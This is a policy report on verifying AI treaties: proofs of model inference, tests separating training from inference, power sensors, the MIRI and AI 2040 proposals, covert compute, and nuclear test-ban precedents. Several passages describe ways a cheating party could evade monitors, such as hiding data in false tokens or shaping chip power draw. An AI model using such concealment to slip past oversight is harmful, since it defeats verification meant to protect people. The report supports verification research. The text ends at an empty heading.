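A zero-knowledge proof lets a Prover convince a Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, for example that a certain answer came from running an approved model on a recorded question. If such proofs took little enough computation, they could replace the sealed room, and the Verifier's computers would not have to handle the Prover's secrets.

Cankaya uses zkLLM, a proof system for language models, to estimate how many chips this kind of checking would need. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If the Verifier chose the requests at random from the 200,000-chip data centre and none of the proofs failed, it could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke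 the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the data centre. This assumes that proving time keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, which nobody has tested on models that large.

In a separate test on very small models in 2026, proving that one token came from the declared model took over a million times as long as producing it. Checking only a random sample of tokens might still make this practical. A data centre that set aside 0.1 percent of its compute could prove one token in a billion, so someone cheating could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before one was checked.

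A cheat could hide about 30 terabytes of data in false tokens and the intermediate results a model produces for them, the size of 30 full updates to a trillion-parameter model. The first estimate of the harm was only a few gigabytes, because it counted a few bytes of hidden information per false token and left out the intermediate results. These take up perhaps 30 kilobytes per token, and the model uses them when it generates later tokens. Moving 30 terabytes out of one rack at 10 MB a second would take about five weeks, so a bandwidth limit would still provide some protection.

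There is also disagreement about how much each proof has to cover. If it must include every earlier token in a conversation, a typical conversation of 10,000 tokens could make the proof require thousands of times more computation. The proof might not need to include those tokens if the Prover had already committed to hashes of the intermediate results. Programming mistakes are another danger, because they have sometimes caused other proof systems to accept false statements.

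Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so they can't easily reproduce the rounding on AI chips. In the 2026 test, a whole-number version of the model took about a tenth as much computation to prove, but the slight mismatch left room for about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review from November, lists seven open problems, including number formats that suit proofs and how to commit to data as it travels across the network. Cankaya assigns the second task to the taps.

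### Telling training from inference without seeing the code

A treaty that allows inference but restricts training needs a way to tell them apart. If the Verifier's computer in the sealed room can read the code, it can compare the code and the model with an approved list. Judging unfamiliar code is much harder. A Prover could disguise the code, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that correctly classifies every possible program by what it does.

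The Prover's secrets would be safer if the Verifier never saw the code. The Verifier would then know only how much data entered and left each computation, and how much compute it used. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test for "compartmentalised" workloads that needs only this information. A workload is compartmentalised if it divides into small pieces that somebody could reproduce separately, using a frozen copy of the model and code, a small input and a limited amount of compute.

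Ordinary inference has this property, since even a million-token input takes up only about 2 MB. Training lacks it because every step builds on the ones before it. Reproducing the final result of a trillion-token training run from the frozen copy would require a million times as much data. A cheat could divide the run into single steps, but each step needs the current state of the training. For a trillion-parameter model, that state could take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times as much as the 2 MB input.

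With a margin that large, compression alone probably wouldn't let a training run pass the test. The paper also argues that even a training method designed to defeat the test could not pass it. That is a strong claim about methods nobody has invented yet, so mathematicians need to try to refute it as much as engineers do.

The test is also weaker against the split described earlier, in which monitored chips run the attempts for reinforcement learning and hidden chips do the learning. Each attempt is real inference, so it divides into small pieces. The Verifier would have to notice that the supposedly frozen model kept changing, or limit how often the Prover could replace it. Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may become less useful as developers get more capability from compute spent after training. A treaty might then have to restrict some kinds of inference too,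 and ruling out training would not be enough.

### Six layers, and what exists of them

Cankaya's design would be only part of a larger system. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. The first layer is security built into the chips. The second uses network taps and the third uses sensors for physical signals such as power use, both separate from the chips. The remaining three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Cankaya's design develops the second layer and avoids relying on the first. It needs the human layers most for undeclared compute, which has no taps.

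Power sensors could support the taps because hidden calculations use electricity. The amount of power a chip draws beyond what its declared work requires limits how much else it could be doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that this limit depends heavily on the minimum energy a hidden operation needs. The lowest-energy operations use about 0.5 picojoules each, but they multiply by zero and compute nothing. For calculations typical of an AI model, the study uses a figure of at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, which makes the limit about five times tighter. It describes this figure as a case study, not a minimum for all useful work.

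A Prover can also control the pattern of power use. In one experiment, a small neural network trained normally while its chip's power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) gives more attention to this kind of evasion than most work on sensors does. It uses measurements from an H200 GPU that include periods of training hidden within a workload declared as serving customers.

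On the report's scale of delivery stages, the parts look like this when judged as tools for a treaty between rivals:

| Part | Stage | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taps that neither side has to trust | Paper | A detailed design; ordinary taps are in commercial use |
| Sealed room | Paper | A design, with simpler precedents from nuclear inspections |
| Bandwidth limits | Paper | Estimates based on smaller training runs |
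| Compartmentalisation test | Paper | A definition, protocols and arguments |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Prototype | A slow program for a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Memory wipes | Prototype | Trials on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype | Proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Power sensors | Prototype | Measurements on an H200, including hidden training |

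None of these works reports an independent adversarial test. The hidden training on the H200 comes closest, but it was part of the study's own data. Nuclear arms control offers a useful precedent for Cankaya's sealed room. Engineers there built devices that examine a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. But those devices perform one fixed check, while the room has to rerun large AI models and apply rules that may change every year.

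## Two treaty designs: MIRI's draft agreement and AI 2040's Plan A

How good the monitoring equipment has to be depends on the agreement it serves. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published the scenario *AI 2040*. It recommends Plan A, which would let AI development continue under joint American and Chinese supervision and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

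Both designs require someone to find most of the world's AI chips and check what they are used for. The designs differ mainly on how long the delay should last and what should happen during it. These choices depend on how hard each design's authors think alignment is.

### MIRI's draft: a halt with no end date

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but both countries could also gather their own evidence.

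MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit, or GPT-4, which used about 21 times the limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

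Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 provides. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, five years to perform 10²⁴, and more than 300 years to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's.

Such a strict limit may be needed because algorithms could improve. If their efficiency improved threefold a year for six years, one year on sixteen chips would achieve what takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than twice the estimate for GPT-5. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

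The chip limit has a gap, at least as the draft summarises it. Someone could keep 20,000 chips in 1,250 buildings, with sixteen in each. Linking them for one large run would break the training limit, but no inspectors would be in the buildings to detect it.

Governments would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. They might have little time to act, because the chips would still exist and a country that left the agreement could start training quickly. MIRI acknowledges that dismantling the chips and their supply chain would extend this warning time to a decade or more. It chose the milder version partly to keep existing AI in use and partly because governments seem more likely to accept it.

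MIRI leaves the conditions for ending the halt open to negotiation. It suggests that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over several years, and that experts should agree their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. If alignment is impossible in principle, researchers would never meet the first condition, and the halt would be permanent unless governments abandoned it.

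### Plan A: grow first, then pause

Summaries of Plan A give different figures. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, checked his against the scenario and its supplements in October 2026, and gives this timetable:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, declare their compute and pause new training |
| 2030 | Training resumes, with nearly all AI research open to the public |
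| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50 percent in a year |
| 2034 | World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents |
| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a cautious move towards superintelligence |

The first checks are crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and within a year the two governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of world compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Engineers also install devices in each country's data centres to confirm that the centres are running only existing models.

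Those figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents worldwide at that point, so compute would grow more than 200-fold by 2034. AI 2040 favours this growth because it would rather have progress come from more chips than from better algorithms. Governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

However, if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. Plan A therefore places new data centres where the rival could destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. This arrangement, called "mutually assured compute destruction", is meant to deprive a defector of its newest chips without killing anyone. Canada and Mongolia would have to host facilities that a great power has plans to attack, and they might reasonably refuse.

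Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, discussed the plan in the 80,000 Hours episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to its summary, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. That roughly matches Cankaya's estimate for network taps.

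Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. That is as short as the most optimistic estimate the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported, or shorter. It may be realistic for taps and bandwidth limits, but it leaves little time for hostile testing.

Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance at between 3 and 15 percent. 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)", and the broader wording may explain the difference. The authors think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent.

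Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how well each course would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. He gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, against 25 percent for the race. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better. (Ryan Greenblatt, also an author, has a separate framework of plans A to E, so the letters don't always mean the same thing.)

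*AI 2040* also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which would halt frontier AI progress for at least a few years, with no fixed end. Lifland doesn't score it in his comparison. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

### What the time is for

Plan A would give alignment research more time, and AI systems would do most of the research. From 2035, vast numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts would work on the problem inside guarded data centres, while people and other AIs monitored them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years.

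So Plan A depends on an intermediate step, in which developers make expert-level AIs honest enough to do useful alignment research, or at least control them well enough to get useful research from them. MIRI thinks this would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not be able to solve the alignment problem, and systems that could solve it might be too dangerous to use. If MIRI is right, developers would spend the first years of Plan A building the systems that a halt should prevent.

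MIRI can't say what would solve the problem instead. Its draft gives human researchers more time but restricts their work. They could still study existing models, but they couldn't train new ones above 10²⁴ FLOP to test their ideas. The ban on research could cause problems too, because some alignment techniques, such as RLHF, also make AI more useful.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that people today might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the commenter would use a long halt to raise human intelligence. The author who replied thought this was very unlikely to happen across the whole population within 60 years, even under a century-long ban on AI. This objection is weaker if a small group of exceptional researchers would be enough to solve alignment.

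Plan A allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved in 2040, so it doesn't commit to building superintelligence on schedule. But the agreement would be harder to maintain by then. Alexander's reasons for not going slower than necessary apply just as much to an extended pause. Arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden projects would also have more time to succeed, and better technology would make dangerous AI easier to train.

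Someone who thinks alignment needs about ten more years, with help from AI, should therefore prefer Plan A, while someone who thinks it needs fifty has reason to prefer a halt but has to explain how the halt would last that long. In both cases verification and alignment research are complements, and Plan A in particular would need many people who can tell good AI-produced alignment research from bad.

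### Chips nobody has declared

Estimates of how much compute might stay undeclared measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamamoto | About 1% | The most either side could still be hiding after the first year of Plan A |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | Existing chips that governments couldn't track down |
| 80,000 Hours | About 1% | AI compute outside large data centres that owners could declare |

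According to Hamamoto, the scenario's figure starts from the compute that sellers have sold but can't trace, which is about 1 percent of the total, mostly because of smuggling and decommissioned chips. Half of that is found in data centres spotted by satellite. Governments then offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

Today's public records are much worse, leaving about 22 percent of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count untraced, though governments could demand the sales records. Smuggling is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The Chinese government could declare these chips under a treaty, but the United States would have no reliable sales records to check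 this against.

By 2029 those 660,000 would be only about 0.2 percent of the scenario's world total. MIRI objects to counting by share, because the danger also depends on the number of unmonitored chips. One percent of 280 million is 2.8 million, and anyone who could link that many at 40 percent utilisation would finish a training run the size of GPT-5's in less than a day.

Plan A assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could still train powerful models. The project could do the same run in under four days and would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

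Plan A's answer is that superintelligence takes years of experiments, not just one large training run. Without a deal, AI developers would be using about 100 million H100-equivalents for research by then, 200 times as many as the covert project. Alexander reports its authors' estimate that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The authors disagreed about how fast the project could go, and it would move faster if it could copy good algorithms from the open research that Plan A requires.

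Growth in monitored compute also helps, because a secret project would fall further behind everyone else. By 2034, 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.005 percent of the world's total. Under a strict halt, the same hidden chips could produce the most advanced AI in the world, because nobody else would be moving ahead. But with a halt, the world would also have fewer robots and automated factories for that AI to use. A country that wanted to turn its secret AI into military power would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice.

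*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* asks for faster progress on reliable lie detectors and on AI systems that could audit a site without revealing its secrets. The hope is that these would help expose secret projects directly in the later years. Either would be very useful, but a treaty signed in 2029 couldn't count on them.

### A much more efficient algorithm

Chip controls work only while dangerous AI needs many chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can keep sharing ideas freely, they will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Governments could then fail to prevent superhuman AI even if they monitored every large data centre in the world.

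MIRI's draft treaty distinguishes steady algorithmic progress, which would give some warning, from sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI could need far less compute than deep learning, and the draft's chip limits couldn't stop it.

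Defenders of Plan A reply, first, that the plan would slow algorithmic progress by steering developers towards larger training runs. That would weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, but wouldn't stop an academic or a small company from finding one.

Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small laboratory with few chips would struggle to discover the important improvements or benefit from them. This is probably the best reply, but the commenter gave no evidence for the figure, and the other 10 percent might be enough.

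The objector's alternative was to have Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and vice versa, while the law kept their discoveries from everyone else. A further reply is that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The objector accepted that this would still carry a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years. On this view, secrecy only delays the discovery.

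Secrecy has a drawback even if it works. One of the scenario's authors worried that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that welcomed Plan A's openness, makes a similar point in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

How soon the objection would matter depends on how many devices a secret training run would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. Nobody could arrange that secretly. But if algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, the same model would need only about one device in every 2,400 to 4,900, which a government might be able to hide. Plan A is supposed to keep progress slower than that, though nobody has shown that its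 incentives would be strong enough.

One contributor to the project proposed the reverse of Plan A, which would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. Algorithms would also improve more slowly, because researchers would have few chips for experiments. The contributor thought this might buy 15 to 30 years on its own. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, but it would not stop the objector's example of a small laboratory with a brilliant idea.

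### Checking what researchers do

MIRI's draft agreement deals with better algorithms by banning the research that produces them. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would watch them through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors at monitored sites would also check that training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

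MIRI's team returned to the subject in 2026 with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which warned that such studies could also teach people how to evade the checks. The tools for verifying research restrictions are much weaker than the ones for data centres, because an interview gives only an impression of whether somebody is lying, while recomputation shows whether the result matches the record.

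Suppose 20 of 20,000 relevant researchers are secretly doing forbidden work. Inspectors who interviewed 3,000 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 20. But if they recognise only one guilty person in ten, the chance of catching anyone falls to 26 percent. If they also wrongly suspect one innocent person in a hundred, they would have about 30 false leads to investigate. These numbers are invented, but they show that a larger sample does little good when the check is unreliable.

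Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects, because the chance that somebody talks rises with the number of people who know. The ban would be hardest to enforce against a handful of theorists working on paper. They are also the people most likely to find an algorithm that needs few chips, which is the discovery that makes the ban necessary.

Plan A mostly avoids this difficulty because nearly all research would be public. Inspectors would need to check that the work in research data centres matched what the owners had published, rather than prove that nobody was doing research. Taps and recomputation could help them check.

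### States that refuse to join

MIRI expects the United States and China to persuade nearly every other country to sign by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused, impose sanctions on them, and disrupt any project there that came close to superintelligence.

Export controls should work better if both powers support them. China would have no reason to help smugglers supply a third country, and the supply chain has few entry points. But Epoch AI's smuggling figures show how badly controls can fail, and under the draft's limit of 16 chips, even a little smuggling would matter. Force is a poor last resort against a state with nuclear weapons, because the members would have to decide, probably on incomplete evidence, whether stopping a suspected AI project was worth risking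 a war.

In Plan A, most of the world joins by the end of 2029. Other countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth. Alexander thinks their membership isn't strictly necessary because no other country could do much with AI alone. That may be true at first, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning that today's largest training runs could eventually fit on academic hardware.

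The share of wealth that Plan A offers other countries isn't very generous either. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's annual dividend for each American adult rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, while the average payment to people elsewhere rises from $1,200 to $9,000. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality. A country that makes essential chip equipment, such as the Netherlands, could probably demand more. But Plan A would let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which gives governments with AI ambitions a much better reason to join than MIRI's halt would.

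### How close the research is to what the treaties need

Both designs are still at the paper stage. MIRI has written a complete text with commentary on each article, and the AI Futures Project's 90 pages come with more than a dozen supplements, but no government has adopted either. This is what they would ask of the technical work:

| Task | MIRI's draft | Plan A | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
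| Finding chips | Groups of more than 16 H100s | Owners of more than about 2,800 H100s | Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 |
| Confirming that a site does no training | At most monitored sites | During the 2029 pause, and at some sites later | Designs and partial prototypes |
| Checking permitted training | Only approved methods, below 10²⁴ FLOP | Work matches what the owner has published | Exact replay is harder than for inference |
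| Checking research | Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers | Mostly unnecessary | No reliable technical tool |
| Removing chips if the deal fails | Disruption by other states | Off-switches, or sites within the rival's reach | Off-switches exist only as designs |

MIRI's draft agreement requires more than Plan A where verification tools are weakest. Its limit on unmonitored chips is about 600 times smaller than the size of the sites that satellites reliably find, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants. Plan A is easier to verify at the start, but someone would have to keep the system secure while the number of chips grows 200-fold.

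Both groups expect governments to start with something less than the full agreement. MIRI proposes stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A government can use subpoenas and inspectors at home, so domestic regulation could begin before anyone has built equipment that rivals would trust.

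Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, but the clearest effect of Plan A so far has been on its authors' priorities. In an early version of the story, the two countries agreed to pause before anyone had built the technology to verify compliance. The authors noticed this and added a crash programme to develop the technology. Since publication they have directed engineers to companies and funders that work on verification, and work has begun on parts of the kit for limiting existing data centres to inference.

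## A precedent: verification research before the nuclear test ban

Supporters of technical governance research argue that governments will want verification tools at short notice, so somebody has to develop them beforehand. The nuclear test ban is the best historical case for checking that argument. In the late 1950s, scientists began working on how to detect secret underground explosions, but governments did not agree to ban underground tests until 1996. The research proved useful, but politics delayed the ban long after seismologists had solved most of the technical problem.

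### The Geneva experts, 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban on tests. The United States wanted to agree on a monitoring system before a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and feared that inspectors would be spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the technical side, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

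The experts agreed that tests in the atmosphere or the ocean would be easy to detect. A deep underground test is harder to detect because the only signals that escape are seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. They had data from just one such test, an American explosion called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

To tell explosions from earthquakes, researchers relied on the "first motion" of the ground at distant stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations.

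*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three proposals for a monitoring network. The Soviets wanted 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The British suggested 160 to 170 posts, which they thought could identify 90 percent of five-kiloton events, and the conference recommended a system based on this compromise. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 percent of events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

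### One set of data, two conclusions

In January 1959, American negotiators presented data from new underground tests and said the recommended system could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the figure turned out to be about zero.

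Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had also worked out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, had suggested the research. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, nevertheless helped present it to the Soviets, who asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it.

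Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the formulas they used to relate an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 3.65 according to the Americans and 4.2 according to the Soviets. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as the explosion, while the Soviets expected 3,000.

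Every scientist sided with his own government, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence in the official records that either side was arguing in bad faith. The data were uncertain enough to support both views.

The formulas seismologists later adopted give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada, about halfway between the two estimates, and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. The different rock there made explosions easier to detect than even the Soviets had claimed.

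### A research programme and a partial ban

In March 1959, an American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology (roughly $200 million in today's money), up from about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government provided the money, and the resulting programme, Vela, set up about 125 standard seismic stations around the world. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts American spending on this seismology at $202 million before 1970. The annual research budgets it lists for 1970 to 1987 total another $262 million, unadjusted for inflation.

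Vela began to affect the negotiations within three years. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would be hard to identify. The United States had wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but by late 1962 it would accept 8 to 10. Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides also discussed putting sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviets would accept three.

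In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It contained no verification provisions, because each side assumed it could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Seismologists discovered a much better way to identify explosions just as the negotiators gave up on a full ban. A 1963 study found that most earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest surface waves from explosions that looked the same size on other measures. By the late 1960s, methods like this gave the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have been about ten times better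 than that capability.

The table shows how estimates of the smallest explosion that monitors could reliably find changed over time. The 1969 figures come from a study by seismologists from ten countries, as reported in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). The others come from Richards and Zavales or follow from their formula for Nevada.

| Date | System | Estimated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | Existing stations | 20 kilotons |
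| 1958 | Network proposed in Geneva | 5 kilotons |
| 1959 | The same network, after new American data | About 20 kilotons |
| 1962 | Network in an American draft treaty | 1.5–3 kilotons in volcanic rock, 10–20 in loose sediment |
| 1969 | Seismic methods of the time | 10 kilotons worldwide, 1–10 in most regions |
| 1996 | Main seismic network of the full test ban | About 0.15 kilotons in Nevada |

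The comparison is loose because the first three figures are for identifying 90 percent of events and the later ones are for detecting them.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

After a 1973 expert meeting in Geneva, two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. Several governments supported the idea, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts.

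The group had no treaty to verify, so it practised mainly on earthquakes. In its first worldwide trial, in 1984, stations sent basic measurements over the channels that weather services used. By the second, in 1991, they could send full recordings by satellite. The third began in January 1995, and more than 50 countries took part. Its prototype data centre ran for five years and catalogued 99,212 events.

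Negotiations on a full ban resumed in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations that report continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. Stations that detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material bring the total to 321, according to *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002). The treaty's data centre in Vienna took over the prototype's software.

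The treaty has not entered into force. The US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway. It had about 300 stations in 2025, according to NORSAR (2025), a Norwegian seismic institute that runs six of them.

### What the research changed

The expert group is the best example of preparation being useful. When governments finally wanted a treaty, they could adopt a seismic system already in full-scale trials. NORSAR (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies and largely credited the group, though NORSAR's own scientists were members. Negotiators also included the three less developed technologies, so twenty years of preparation was probably more than a treaty strictly needed. The preparation still helped with those technologies, because negotiators modelled their networks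 on the seismic one.

Vela also removed part of a real obstacle by reducing the number of inspections the Americans wanted. Better seismology could also prevent false accusations. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the later formulas, a Soviet test at the limit would have looked like about 470 kilotons to anyone who assumed Soviet rock was like Nevada's. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that talks between 1982 and 1990 on verifying this limit changed attitudes to Soviet compliance and showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

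Politics delayed a full ban more than the limits of seismology did. By the late 1960s, seismologists could do what the United States had asked for in 1963, yet a full ban took nearly thirty more years. Even in 1963, better seismology might not have secured one. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial ban on condition that extensive underground testing continued, so they had reason to oppose a full ban however well it could be monitored.

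The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, a technical capability, from verification, which is whether that capability is enough for national security. Research improves monitoring, but opponents of a treaty can always demand that it detect smaller explosions. In a report written more than a decade after the treaty opened for signature, Van der Vink estimated that fewer than about one seismic event a year remained hard to identify, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

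Research can also make an agreement harder to reach. The cavity theory was correct in principle, but Berkner's panel thought a tenfold reduction in the signal more likely than a 300-fold one. American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons and expected it to cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it. Adversarial tests of AI monitoring equipment are still necessary, but they will probably find real weaknesses too, which opponents of a treaty could exaggerate in the same way.

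The time between research and use varied widely. Vela began in 1959, and its first satellites were monitoring for explosions soon after the 1963 treaty, according to DARPA's *Vela*. The expert group worked for twenty years before its system became part of a treaty. Some methods based on seismic waves recorded closer to an explosion were still being developed in 1996 and came into routine use only in 2004 or 2005.

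American seismology survived these long delays partly because it also helped the Defense Department track other countries' weapons development, as the National Academies point out. AI verification research might likewise need a second use, such as protecting data centres from theft, to keep its funding if treaty talks fail.

### Nuclear safeguards, tool by tool

The test ban deals with explosions, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a problem more like that of AI chips. It has to check that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 of the agency's tools and looks for AI equivalents. She considers how technically complex each would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want to use it and how soon it could be ready.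 The main text discusses three:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers disclose more about compute use, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

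These ratings depend mostly on how much permission each tool needs. Listing the chips in a building is technically easy, but Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand the list, and another engineer could do little to change that. An independent research group could build the public database without anyone's permission, but a secret project would try to avoid being listed in it.

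The IAEA gets much of its strength from comparing what countries declare with its own inspections and open sources, and Krawec recommends the same approach for AI. However, many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material directly. Inspectors can identify enriched uranium by its radiation, but a chip training a banned model is physically the same as one answering customers' questions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

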